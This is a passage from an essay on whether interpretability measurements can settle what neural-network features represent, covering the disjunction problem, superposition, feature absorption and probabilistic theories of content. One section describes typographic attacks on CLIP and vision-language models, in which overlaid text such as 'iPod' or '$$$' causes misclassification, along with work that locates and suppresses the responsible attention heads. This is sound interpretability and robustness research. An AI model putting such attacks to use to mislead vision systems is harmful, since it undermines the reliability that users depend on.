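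Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the disjunction problem to argue that comparing two networks' activations cannot settle what their internal states represent. The comparison computes a number K_f(x_i, x_j) that measures how similar network f's activations are for two inputs x_i and x_j, and does the same for a second network g. The networks are aligned if pairs of inputs that are similar in f also tend to be similar in g. Landau and Keren point out that this is still a measure of how activations covary with inputs. It can show that two networks organise information alike, but not why an internal state has one content rather than another, or which of its activations are errors.

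Adding a second network doesn't help to separate the two cases. Suppose that f and g both place cows at night close to horses. Their alignment on these images will be equally high whether both networks mistake the cows for horses or both have a feature for "horse or cow at night". Agreement between two observers is evidence against error only if they are unlikely to make the same error, and two networks that receive the same dark photographs have the same reason to make it.

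Landau and Keren also cite a technical reply to the hypothesis, in which Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, although a more local kind remained. Landau and Keren take the result as a sign that the philosophical worry has practical consequences. The result does show that measured similarity can mislead, but a better-calibrated measure can remove alignment that is due to chance. The correlation between the horse direction and cows at night isn't due to chance, and the disjunction problem would remain even if every measurement were perfect.

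They still consider the engineering use of the word "representation" legitimate, and they accept that alignment is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. They argue that to say what those structures represent, researchers would have to identify which parts of a network carry content, how those parts contribute to success and failure at a task, and what downstream components do with them. They name mechanistic interpretability as a way to find this out, but they don't work through a case in which such an analysis selects "horse" over "horse or cow at night".

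## What makes real features fire where their concept is absent?

The horse direction that fires on cows at night is an invented example, but stray firings are common in real networks and have at least seven possible causes. The network may have made a mistake, or it may have made none and the problem may lie in the label, the threshold, the data or the method that found the direction. Several of these causes can affect the same feature.

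### An error in an earlier layer

A feature in a late layer receives only what earlier layers have computed. If those layers turn the outline of a dark cow into the same numbers as the outline of a horse, a horse feature will fire on the cow. The feature is responding correctly to its input, which the earlier layers got wrong.

The best-known candidate comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat. CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. In a post about the same work, OpenAI described how such errors can arise through a single neuron. CLIP's "finance neuron" responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a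 dog as a piggy bank by using written dollar signs to make this neuron fire.

Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how text in a picture is processed through the network. They wrote a wrong label at a random place on each picture and trained two probes at every layer, one for the object and one for the written word. The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and was more than 99% accurate in the final layer of every model they tested. The sharp rise came only after certain attention heads (components that move information from one part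 of the input to another) that concentrated on the patches of the picture containing text. Hufe and colleagues then removed the contribution of a small set of these heads, at most 10.1% of all heads, to the summary of the image. Accuracy on pictures with misleading text rose by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that searching by attention weights becomes noisier in deeper models, and proposes a different way to find the responsible heads.

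The text causes the wrong answer, and we know roughly where it enters. The finance neuron misfired if it stands for piggy banks. But if it stands for finance in any medium, it fired correctly on "$$$", and the error came later, when something turned "finance" into "piggy bank". The meerkat's 95.5% doesn't show that CLIP mistook the animal for an iPod, because the picture contained both a meerkat and the word "iPod", and CLIP had to divide its probability among labels that each name one thing. The experiments on attention heads don't settle whether the finance neuron misfired, and they used a different type of CLIP model from the one with the neuron.

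### Overlapping directions

Because features in superposition are not quite perpendicular, activity in one leaks into the readings of others. Suppose that each feature j has a direction **w**_j of length 1 and a value x_j, and that the activation is the sum of all the values times their directions:

**a** = Σ_j x_j **w**_j

The reading of feature i is **w**_i · **a**. Since **w**_i · **w**_i = 1, this comes to

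reading_i = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (**w**_i · **w**_j) x_j.

The first term is the feature's own value and the rest is interference. Suppose the horse and cow directions have a dot product of 0.3. A picture shows a cow and no horse, so the cow feature has the value 1 and the horse feature has the value 0. The reading on the horse direction is 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If the threshold is 0.25, the horse feature fires because of interference from the cow feature, not because the network has misclassified the cow as a horse.

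This version would also fire on cows by day. To limit the false firings to cows at night, suppose instead that the horse direction overlaps by 0.15 with both the cow direction and a direction for darkness. A cow by day and an empty street at night each give a reading of 0.15, while a cow at night gives 0.30 and crosses the threshold. The firing record now looks exactly like that of a feature for "horse or cow at night", although the network has no such feature. Interference can also cause misses. If a horse feature has the value 0.5 and another feature with the value 1 has an overlap of −0.3 with it, the horse feature reads only 0.2.

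A reading of 0.3 counts as a firing because the researcher set the threshold at 0.25, but the network may not have the same threshold. If the next layer is unaffected by anything below 0.4, the leak has no effect there.

An overlap of 0.3 would also be surprising if directions were random, because two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 1/√512, or 0.04. Ten active features with overlaps of 0.03 can together produce 0.3, but a single overlap that large needs an explanation other than chance.

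In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for such overlaps in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each and defined the interference between two features as the cosine similarity of their directions (**w**_i · **w**_j in the formula). To compare the features' meanings, they had a language model describe each feature and measured how similar the descriptions were. They kept pairs with interference above 0.4, similarity of meaning below 0.2, and a close counterpart in the other model. One such pairing was locations and the data types of programming languages.

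Two language models then judged 459,229 of these pairs, looking for less obvious connections such as cause and effect or a shared word root. At least one judge found a plausible connection in only 27.7% of them. In a second test, a judge compared each of 3,800 overlapping pairs with a pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose overlap was much smaller. It picked the overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Overlap is therefore related to meaning, but mostly in ways that neither the descriptions nor the judges capture.

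Gong and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, concluded that superposition is not random. If they are right, a second network may well have the same leak as the first, which is another reason why agreement between networks doesn't show that a firing is correct. However, the count of pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single dictionary of 32,768 features contains about 537 million pairs, and even a large number of striking matches may be a tiny fraction of them. The study also measures meaning using descriptions of what makes the features fire, so two features could seem unrelated just because one description is wrong.

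### One direction with several uses

A network can also use one direction for several things without confusing them. For example, two units can distinguish three animals if a horse activates only the first unit, a cow only the second, and a donkey both. The first unit fires on both horses and donkeys, but the next layer can tell them apart because the second unit is silent for horses and active for donkeys. The first unit's response to donkeys is therefore part of the code rather than a misfire, and "horse" would be the wrong label for the unit.

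Goh and colleagues inspected 50 neurons sampled from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable. They judged another 18%, or nine neurons, to be polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. They judged by the images and words that activated each neuron most, and by synthetic images optimised to activate it. This evidence shows that the nine neurons respond to several kinds of input, but not that later layers use each kind.

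It is also sometimes unclear whether a neuron responds to several kinds of thing or only one. One CLIP neuron responds to spiders, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man in costume, which might be three contents or one broad topic. Goh and colleagues generally thought of such neurons as topic features, which would make this one monosemantic even though it fires on varied inputs.

### Something the label misses

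Sometimes a feature stands for one thing that nobody thought to put on the list. The unit that Mu and Andreas found to respond to vertical rails was a case of this kind. Arithmetic provides a cleaner one. A network that has to multiply x by y can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

A unit that helps compute the first term will be active when either x or y is large. Someone who varies one quantity at a time would label it "x or y", but the unit represents their sum, which is a single quantity and involves no mistake.

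For language models, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested an explanation that is easy to overlook. A neuron that fires on texts about lenders and on texts about riversides seems to combine two unrelated concepts, but perhaps it just responds to the word "bank". To separate the effects of word and meaning, they compared the activations for pairs of sentences of four kinds:

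| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | Word and meaning shared | Only the word shared |
| **Different word** | Only the meaning shared | Neither shared |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which human annotators had marked the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses, and used synonyms for the pairs that share only a meaning. If M is the average similarity of the activations in each kind of pair, their "lexical contribution ratio" is

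R_lex = (M_only word − M_only meaning) / (M_both − M_neither).

A positive value means that sharing a word makes the activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. The value was positive in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as one would expect if the network gradually disambiguates the word. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning.

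Sparse autoencoders did not remove the effect. Of the features active on these words, 18–36% responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result. It would be wrong to label a feature for the word "horse" as "animal", which would make it seem to misfire on a clothes horse. The label "animal or laundry rack" would also be wrong, because the feature represents the word rather than its meanings.

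The experiment is good evidence that word form matters, but the figure for sparse autoencoders probably overstates how many features represent a word. A feature counts as "sense-blind" if it fires on both senses of a word and its average activations for them differ by less than half a standard deviation. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example, feature 5132 of a GPT-2 autoencoder, meets this test for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes lexical form, but a feature that fires on nearly half of all inputs will meet the test for many words without representing any of them. Their estimate for neurons is more modest. When they subtracted the expected effect of word form from a standard polysemanticity score, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic, and 10.4% on average across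 layers. They regard this as a lower bound because the correction included only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

### Degrees that a threshold hides

A feature's reading can express a degree of confidence, and using a threshold to turn it into yes or no can create apparent errors. Suppose a horse feature is perfectly calibrated, so that a reading of 0.3 means a 30% chance of a horse. It gives this reading for 100 dark pictures, of which 30 show horses and 70 show cows. With a threshold of 0.25, the feature counts as firing on all 100 pictures, including 70 misfires on cows, while a threshold of 0.5 gives no firings and 30 missed horses. Yet the feature never classified any of the pictures as a horse, and if they look alike, no better reading was possible. Keeping the exact readings would avoid these artificial errors, but it still wouldn't settle what the feature represents,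 for the reason given in the previous section.

CLIP's neuron for Donald Trump shows how misleading an activation threshold can be. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that activated the neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker positive activations. The neuron would therefore appear to represent "Trump or Pence or Bannon" at a low threshold and almost only Trump at a high one.

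These graded readings may reflect how closely a person is associated with Trump rather than confidence that the image shows him. A clear photograph of Pence gives little reason to suspect that it shows Trump. Goh and colleagues noticed that the readings follow an informal sense of how closely people are associated with Trump, and they described the neuron as a landscape of associations with him at the peak. If this is right, "Trump" is too narrow a label for the neuron, and a moderate reading for Pence is accurate.

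### A direction that the network does not use

Every method in the first section produces a direction, whether or not the network uses it. If horses usually appear in meadows in the researcher's pictures, a method may return a direction that mixes "horse" and "meadow".

Taking the difference in means can produce a horse feature that fires on an empty meadow. Suppose a horse adds (1, 0) to the activation and a meadow adds (0, 2). In the researcher's data, 90% of the horse pictures and 10% of the others show a meadow. The average activations are (1, 1.8) and (0, 0.2), so the difference is (1, 1.6), and the halfway threshold is 2.1. An empty meadow has a reading of 3.2 on this direction and a horse in a stable has a reading of 1, so the feature fires for the meadow but not for the horse. The network's own horse direction, (1, 0), would have classified both pictures correctly.

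Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied this problem by controlling the correlations in their training data. They generated 382,884 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then varied how strongly pairs of properties, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. At each level of correlation, they trained probes and several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The language models stayed the same, so any decline in the results had to come from the probes and autoencoders.

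For each property, Mueller and colleagues took the single feature that correlated best with it, then averaged these correlations over the properties. Probes did best, scoring far higher than the autoencoders. They held up fairly well until the correlation between the properties reached 0.5, after which most methods, including probes, got worse. A contrastive autoencoder called an SSAE stayed stable until the correlation was nearly perfect. In the meadow example, the correlation is 0.8 if half of the pictures show horses, which is in the range where most methods got worse.

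Most of the autoencoders' features were sensitive to only one property, while each property was spread over many features. A probe needed at least ten features before adding more made little difference. The features looked well separated on these correlational measures, but when the researchers changed features by hand, this generally affected several properties.

#### Feature absorption

A sparse autoencoder can return the wrong direction even when it reconstructs the activations perfectly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It predicted the first letter with an F1 of 0.81 but failed to fire on the word "short", although the language model could spell that word. A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about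 a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". When the researchers removed that component from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the spelling task.

The cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" by two perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each must activate both on the word "short", each with a value of 1, so a penalty equal to the sum of the values is 2. If it instead learns one feature that points along the sum of the two directions, that feature can reconstruct the same activation with a value of √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty by keeping the "starts with S" feature inactive whenever "short" appears.

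Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in an artificial setting with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them all. When one occurred only together with another, more general one, the feature for the general direction did not fire in the cases where both were present. They then found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders.

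Such a feature seems to fire correctly in most cases and miss a few for no clear reason. The label "starts with S, except for short" would describe how the autoencoder keeps fewer features active, not a category that the language model uses. Absorption can also make a feature fire where its concept is absent, depending on which vector one uses. The encoder may fire the "short" feature only on "short", while the feature's decoder direction mixes "short" with "starts with S". In the example with two perpendicular directions, any other word that starts with S has a reading of 0.71 on the mixed direction. A researcher who uses the decoder direction to detect "short" could therefore see it fire on "stone".

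Later work has made absorption easier to measure and reduce. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, extended the measure to cases where the general feature still fires weakly or where several specific features together take its place. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B after training that disrupts patterns of words occurring together. *C2R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency across samples, which lowered an absorption score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.1985 to 0.0590. A stronger penalty lowered it to 0.0425, but the autoencoder then preserved the language model's behaviour less well. Absorption was no worse for rare letters than for common ones, so a lack of examples doesn't seem to be the main cause.

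*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for something closer to the reverse, in which a general direction takes the place of specific ones. Suppose k kinds of fruit are active at once, and each differs from the general "fruit" direction by an amount α. Keeping k separate features costs λk, where λ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. Using only the general direction costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of α² for each fruit. The general direction is therefore cheaper when λ exceeds

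λ_c = α²k / (k − 1).

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the critical value is 0.375. Above it, an autoencoder does better by learning one direction for fruit than separate ones for apples, bananas and pears. If the same happened with hoofed animals, and the texts or pictures used to label the feature were mostly about horses, the researcher would see a "horse" feature that also fires on cows. The network might still represent horses and cows separately.

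### Wrong labels in the data

Finally, the image may contain a horse that the annotators missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the direction fired on 88 of the 8,800 images that were labeled as showing neither horses nor night cows. If annotators had overlooked a horse in 93 of those images, about 1%, the direction's usual firing rate of 0.95 for horses would account for all 88 firings, and every supposed misfire in that category would be correct.

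Mislabeling is a much less plausible explanation for the 180 firings on night cows, because about 189 of the 200 "cows" would have to be horses. Random errors can't produce that many wrong labels, but annotators working from the same dark photographs may make systematic errors, and checking the labels again under the same conditions would repeat them.

Wrong labels can also make a selective feature look unselective. If a tenth of the sentences for each sense of "bank" were labeled with the other sense, the measured difference between a neuron's average activations for the two senses would shrink by a fifth. A study like Ait Hou and Hwa's would then count too many neurons as insensitive to word sense.

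### The records compared

All seven causes can make the horse direction fire on horses and on cows at night. Their other expected effects differ somewhat, but it is easy to mistake one cause for another. For instance, overlaps with "cow" and "darkness" look like a second use of the direction, and a mixed direction looks like a feature for something that has no name.

| Cause | Likely readings on night cows | What else the record may contain | Is the firing an error by the network? |
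|---|---|---|---|
| Error in an earlier layer | High, as for horses | More stray firings when pictures are dark or blurred | Yes, but it began before this feature |
| Overlapping directions | Often just above the threshold | Weaker readings on day cows; firings on unrelated things | Only if later layers respond to the leak |
| Several uses | High | Firings on two or more distinct groups of inputs | No |
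| Something the label misses | High | Firings on anything that shares the unnamed property | No |
| Graded confidence | Intermediate | Night cows drop out when the threshold rises | No |
| Direction the network does not use | High or low, depending on the researcher's data | Firings on whatever accompanied horses there; with absorption, silence on some clear cases | No, the method is at fault |
| Wrong labels in the data | High, because the animals are horses | Scattered exceptions, or clusters where annotators see poorly | No |

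## Can a better statistical measure settle the content?

Researchers can compute many quantities from a firing record besides accuracy, F1 and correlation, and they may have been using the wrong ones. A defender of correlation can accept that the mistaken-horse account and the disjunctive account make every record equally likely, because that matters only if the content is a hidden fact to be inferred from the record. If a feature's content is instead whatever stands in the right probabilistic relation to its firing, anyone who knows the probabilities and the right rule can calculate the content. Such a theory would suit neural networks well, because researchers can run a network on as many images as they like and measure the probabilities closely.

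### Eight rules for reading content off probabilities

Roche and Sober looked for such a rule. They call a theory purely probabilistic if the content depends only on a list of candidates, all of them things that can cause the state, and on the probabilities that connect them to it. Write F for "the direction fires" and X for a candidate such as "there is a horse". Their eight basic theories then look like this:

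| X is the content if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| P(X given F) = 1 | Fails | Fails |
| P(F given X) = 1 | Can handle | Fails |
| P(X given F) > P(X) | Can handle | Fails |
| P(F given X) > P(F) | Can handle | Fails |
| P(X given F) is higher than for any rival ("most probable given firing") | Fails | Can handle |
| P(F given X) is higher than for any rival ("makes firing most probable") | Can handle | Fails |
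| P(X given F) − P(X) is larger than for any rival | Can handle | Fails |
| P(F given X) − P(F) is larger than for any rival | Can handle | Fails |

The two rules that require an increase in probability are equivalent, so Roche and Sober count them as one. Strictly, the last rule is also equivalent to "makes firing most probable", because subtracting the same P(F) from every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged. Removing both duplicates leaves six distinct theories and doesn't change any of the verdicts.

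"Can handle" is a weak claim, because one favourable set of probabilities is enough to support it, however unrealistic. In Roche and Sober's example of the disjunction problem, X always produces the state, while Y produces it only about 15% of the time, against an overall rate of about 45%. Y therefore makes the state less likely. Night cows, by contrast, make the horse direction more likely to fire, at 90% of the time against an overall rate of 12%.

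When two candidates X and Y exclude each other, the increase in probability for "X or Y" is the sum of the increases for X and Y. The rule that selects the candidate with the largest increase therefore selects "X or Y" over either one alone whenever firing makes both more likely. In the 10,000 images, firing raises the probability of a horse by 0.68 and of a night cow by 0.13, so it raises the probability of "horse or cow at night" by 0.81. The rule can return "horse" only if firing makes a night cow less likely.

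### Two of the rules on the image counts

Picking the content that is most probable given firing can never favor "horse" over "horse or cow at night", whatever the counts, because every horse also counts as a "horse or cow at night". Of the 1,218 firings here, 950 are horses and 180 are cows at night, which gives probabilities of 0.78 and 0.15. The probability of the disjunction is their sum, 0.93.

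"Makes firing most probable" reverses the direction of the conditional probability, and on these counts it gives the answer that most people would want:

| Candidate | Firing rate in the example | If night cows fire at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Cow at night | 0.900 | 0.970 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.942 | 0.953 |

"Horse" has the best score in the first column only because horses happen to make the direction fire slightly more reliably than night cows do. If 194 of the 200 night cows made it fire, the content would be "cow at night", and all 950 firings on horses would be errors.

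The disjunction can't come first in either column. The feature's firing rate for "horse or cow at night" is the average of its rates for horses and night cows, weighted by how common they are, and that average can't exceed the larger of the two rates. The rule therefore avoids unwanted disjunctions by excluding all of them, including the content of a feature that really does stand for "horse or cow at night". Fodor wanted a theory to allow both kinds of state, but each of these rules allows only one.

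### Why the nearer cause wins

A horse affects the direction only through a chain of causes. Somebody leaves a horse in a field, light from the horse produces a horse-like pattern of pixels, and the pattern makes the direction fire. A theory handles the distality problem if it can select the horse as the content, rather than the earlier cause or the pixels. Roche and Sober assume that each link makes the later ones more likely and that a link nearer the firing "screens off" those before it, so once we know whether the pattern is present, learning whether there is a horse doesn't change the probability of firing.

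These assumptions sink "makes firing most probable". Write C for the horse-like pattern. Then

P(F given X) = P(C given X) × P(F given C) + P(not C given X) × P(F given not C).

This is another weighted average, and P(F given C) is the larger of the two numbers being averaged, so the pattern scores higher than the horse unless every horse produces the pattern. Suppose 97% of horse images contain the pattern, and the direction fires on 98% of images with the pattern and on none without it. The direction then fires on 0.97 × 0.98 = 95% of horse images, as in the example, but the pattern scores 98% and is taken as the content.

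Pearson's correlation doesn't help, because the pattern always correlates better with the firing than the horse does. Mutual information fails because, as with probes, processing can't create information. The firing depends on the horse only through the pattern, so the firing carries at least as much information about the pattern as about the horse.

The rule "most probable given firing" can avoid this result if the nearer cause is rare enough. In the case Roche and Sober construct, X is present in 68% of firings and the nearer cause in 63%, because some firings occur with X present and the nearer cause absent. But this rule also always prefers the disjunction.

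Roche and Sober call handling both problems "the hard problem". None of the eight theories can do it, and neither can any of the 240 hybrids they build by joining the basic conditions with "and" or "or". Suppose the content must be both the candidate that is most probable given firing and the candidate that makes firing most probable. The first condition excludes "horse" in every disjunction case, and the second excludes it in every distality case. If meeting either condition is enough, the first lets in the disjunction and the second lets in the pixels. The remaining combinations fail in similar ways.

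One of their replies does solve the hard problem as they define it. It measures support by the increase in the *square* of a candidate's probability:

P(X given F)² − P(X)².

Roche and Sober found one set of probabilities for which this rule selects X over the disjunction, and another for which it selects X over both the earlier and the nearer cause. They don't believe the rule is the right theory of content, and they ask why one should square the probabilities rather than cube them. They also prove that it fails when both causes make the state more likely. On the image counts, the rule gives 0.60 for "horse", 0.02 for "cow at night" and 0.85 for the disjunction. They hope some untried formula might do better only because one purely probabilistic theory passed a test that hundreds of others had failed.

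### Greatest surprise reduction

The philosopher Daniel Weissglass has proposed a theory that uses information in place of raw probability. The surprisal of an event e is −log₂ P(e), so an event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and rarer events have more. A signal usually makes some events less surprising. According to the greatest-surprise-reduction theory, its content is the event whose surprisal it lowers most:

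reduction = log₂ [P(e given signal) / P(e)].

A signal that makes no event less surprising has no content. One of Weissglass's invented signals reduces the surprisal of "horse" by 1.43 bits and that of "horse or cow" by only 0.91, so it means "horse" and is in error when a cow produces it. The theory even allows a signal to be wrong most of the time. Another signal occurs more often with ducks than with chickens but means "chicken", because it raises the probability of chickens by a larger factor.

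If P(e) is the event's overall share of the images, the horse direction reduces surprisal by 2.96 bits for "horse", 2.95 for "horse or cow at night" and 2.89 for "cow at night", so "horse" scores highest by about a hundredth of a bit. Weissglass defines P(e) as the event's average probability across all the signals in the system, which may differ from its overall share. If we treat firing and not firing as two signals with equal weight, the values become 0.990, 0.988 and 0.978 bits. Both definitions always give the same order when there are only two signals.

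The order matches that of "makes firing most probable" because of Bayes' rule, which implies

P(e given F) / P(e) = P(F given e) / P(F).

P(F) is the same for every event, so choosing the event with the greatest reduction in surprisal always means choosing the one with the highest firing rate. The theory therefore has the same problems as that rule. The direction would mean "cow at night" if night cows made it fire 97% of the time, and it would mean the horse-like pattern if that pattern were on the list of events.

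The theory allows disjunctive contents when events tie for the greatest reduction. Exact ties would be very rare, so Weissglass replaces each value with a range that reflects the system's imprecision, and counts an event as tied if its range falls within the top event's range. Whether 2.89 bits ties with 2.96 then depends on how wide the ranges are, which the theory doesn't specify.

Weissglass also concedes that the theory presupposes a way of dividing the world into events but doesn't supply one. In the earlier example, all 120 night cows in profile made the direction fire. If we list "cow at night in profile" as a separate event, it reduces surprisal by 3.04 bits and becomes the direction's content, even though the network hasn't changed.

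### A defence of correlational theories

Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that a correlational theory doesn't need a perfect correlation. If a state means p whenever it is positively correlated with p, it can still occur without p, and it is then false. They are right that Fodor's argument fails against this theory if the theory only has to allow for error. But firing correlates positively with horses, with night cows and with the disjunction of the two, so the theory assigns all three contents to the direction. A firing on a night cow is then false if the content is "horse" and true under the other two.

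The defence has two further parts, and Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, develop them at length. The first is a reason to expect errors in general. Imagine a frog that can't tell flies from small metal pellets. It believes "fly or pellet" whenever either appears, is never wrong, and always eats. A second frog has separate beliefs for flies and for pellets, sometimes confuses them, and eats only what it believes to be a fly. Let b be the benefit of eating a fly and c the cost of eating a pellet. Let s_f and s_p be the frequencies of flies and pellets, and e_f and e_p the probabilities that the second frog mistakes one for the other. The second frog does better on average exactly when

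c × s_p × (1 − e_p) > b × s_f × e_f.

If there are five pellets for every fly, and eating a pellet does 80 units of harm while eating a fly brings 2 units of benefit, a creature that tries to tell them apart does better than one that always eats both. This holds even if it mistakes each for the other 99% of the time, because it sometimes declines a pellet. Natural selection can therefore favour a creature that has false beliefs over one that never does.

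By analogy, this could justify higher starting odds for the mistaken-horse account. But the comparison starts from stipulated beliefs for each frog. It doesn't explain how to tell which frog is which from their neural records, and it relies on advantages and disadvantages that are not part of those records.

The other part of the defence compares causal models. Roche and Sober adopt the working assumption that a neural state means P precisely when P raises the probability of the state, other causes being equal. Hypotheses about meaning then become hypotheses about causes, and the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), a standard statistical tool, can score them:

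AIC = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters.

The subtraction penalises models that fit the data only because they are flexible, and a higher score means better expected predictions of new data. "Flies cause the state" and "flies or pellets cause the state" have one adjustable parameter each, so the one that fits better scores higher. If pellets hardly ever trigger the state, "flies" scores higher, and the frog has some false beliefs.

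We can do the same with the 10,000 images. A horses-only model has one firing rate for horses and another for everything else, while a disjunctive model groups night cows with the horses. The record's natural log probability is about −1,404 under the horses-only model and −760 under the disjunctive model, a difference of 644 in favor of the disjunctive model. A model with separate rates for horses and night cows scores about 2 higher still, after the penalty for its extra parameter, and under the working assumption the direction would then mean both. If only ten night cows had made the direction fire, the horses-only model would have scored about 354 higher than the disjunctive one.

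The working assumption explains why this seems to contradict the earlier result that the likelihoods are always equal. It implies that if the direction means "horse", night cows make it fire no more often than houses or trees do. This amounts to assuming that a horse feature doesn't regularly mistake night cows for horses. Roche and Sober don't claim that the assumption is an adequate theory of content. They set aside what makes a state mean one thing and ask what counts as evidence that it does. They also stress that AIC estimates predictive accuracy, and that a model known to be false can predict better than a true one. AIC can therefore favor "horse" or the disjunction for forecasting when the direction will fire without showing that the favored label is the content.

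### "Looks like a horse"

Perhaps both labels are wrong and the direction means "looks like a horse". Roche and Sober allow for such content when they call the word "or" a distraction in the disjunction problem. It seems odd to credit a frog that can't tell flies from pellets with a belief about flies or pellets, but not with a belief about small dark objects, which include both. Likewise, "looks like a horse" is short, and it explains why the direction fires on horses and some cows but not on houses. It also makes new predictions, for example that the direction will fire on a statue of a horse.

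The label "looks like a horse" needs a standard for what counts as looking like one. If the standard is whatever appearance makes the direction fire, the direction can't misfire, and the label adds nothing to the firing record. If the standard is human judgment, the label can be wrong, but the record can't settle whether it is. For example, if the direction also fires on a rocking chair that nobody finds horse-like, the record is consistent with either a misfire or a direction that means "looks like a horse or like that chair".

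Under this label, the direction represents an appearance rather than an animal. If a later layer represents a cow seen at night as a horse, the mistake is in that layer. This may correctly describe some features, especially in early layers. But if we described every feature this way, no part of the network could be wrong about anything except appearances.

Statistical measures can also favor a system's internal states over appearances. Roche and Sober quote Artiga and Sebastián, who discuss a brain area that responds to faces. Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories based on statistical dependence would make its activity represent earlier brain activity, and that excluding brain states would still leave contents such as "face-looking thing." In a neural network, one layer's activations usually determine the next layer's exactly, so a description of the previous layer's state predicts a feature's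 firing better than any description of the picture could. Someone who prefers "looks like a horse" to "horse" because it fits better should, for the same reason, prefer a description of the previous layer's state.

### Simplicity

Most people would probably choose "horse" over "horse or cow at night" because it is simpler. Bayes' rule can express this preference as prior odds, which break the tie between the two labels. Suppose a language has eight symbols, among them "horse", "cow", "night", "and", "or" and "not", and each takes 3 bits. Ignoring brackets, "horse" takes 3 bits and "horse or (cow and night)" takes 15. If every additional bit halves a label's prior probability, "horse" starts out 2¹² = 4,096 times as probable. The likelihoods are equal, so the odds stay the same after any number of images.

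But the odds depend on the language. Suppose a language has one word, "horrow", for "horse or cow at night", and another, "nightcow", for a cow at night. "Horrow" takes 3 bits in this language, and "horse" becomes "horrow and not nightcow", which takes 12. The disjunctive content now starts out 512 times as probable as "horse". Normally such differences matter less as data accumulate, because the evidence eventually outweighs the starting odds. Here both accounts fit the data equally well, so the odds set by the choice of language never change.

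"Horse" is a natural word for us and "horrow" isn't, which is a sensible reason to prefer "horse" on a chart that people will read. To justify the same preference about the network, we would need to know that it divides animals as we do, which is part of what we wanted to find out. Roche and Sober list language-dependence among the open questions about AIC, and one of their own examples shows a similar sensitivity. A model in which flies cause the frog's state scores −3.3 and beats a model with ten different retinal states, which scores −10.1 because it has ten adjustable parameters. If all ten retinal states raise the probability by the same amount, one parameter is enough, and the retinal model wins with −1.1. Roche and Sober think the ten-parameter version is often more realistic, but their reason comes from research on perception, not from AIC.

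A full description of the mistaken-horse account is also longer than its label, because it must add that the feature often misfires on cows at night. It therefore needs the words "cow" and "night" as well. The account is shorter than the polysemantic one only if we count the label and ignore the list of errors.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write the label plus the number needed to record which images make the direction fire, given the label. If each label has one firing rate for the images it covers and another for the rest, the record takes about 2,026 bits with "horse" and 1,096 with "horse or cow at night". The longer label takes 12 more bits to write in the first language but shortens the record by 930. The disjunction therefore gives the shorter total description, although a preference for short labels alone would favour "horse".

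### Why efficient autoencoders mix concepts

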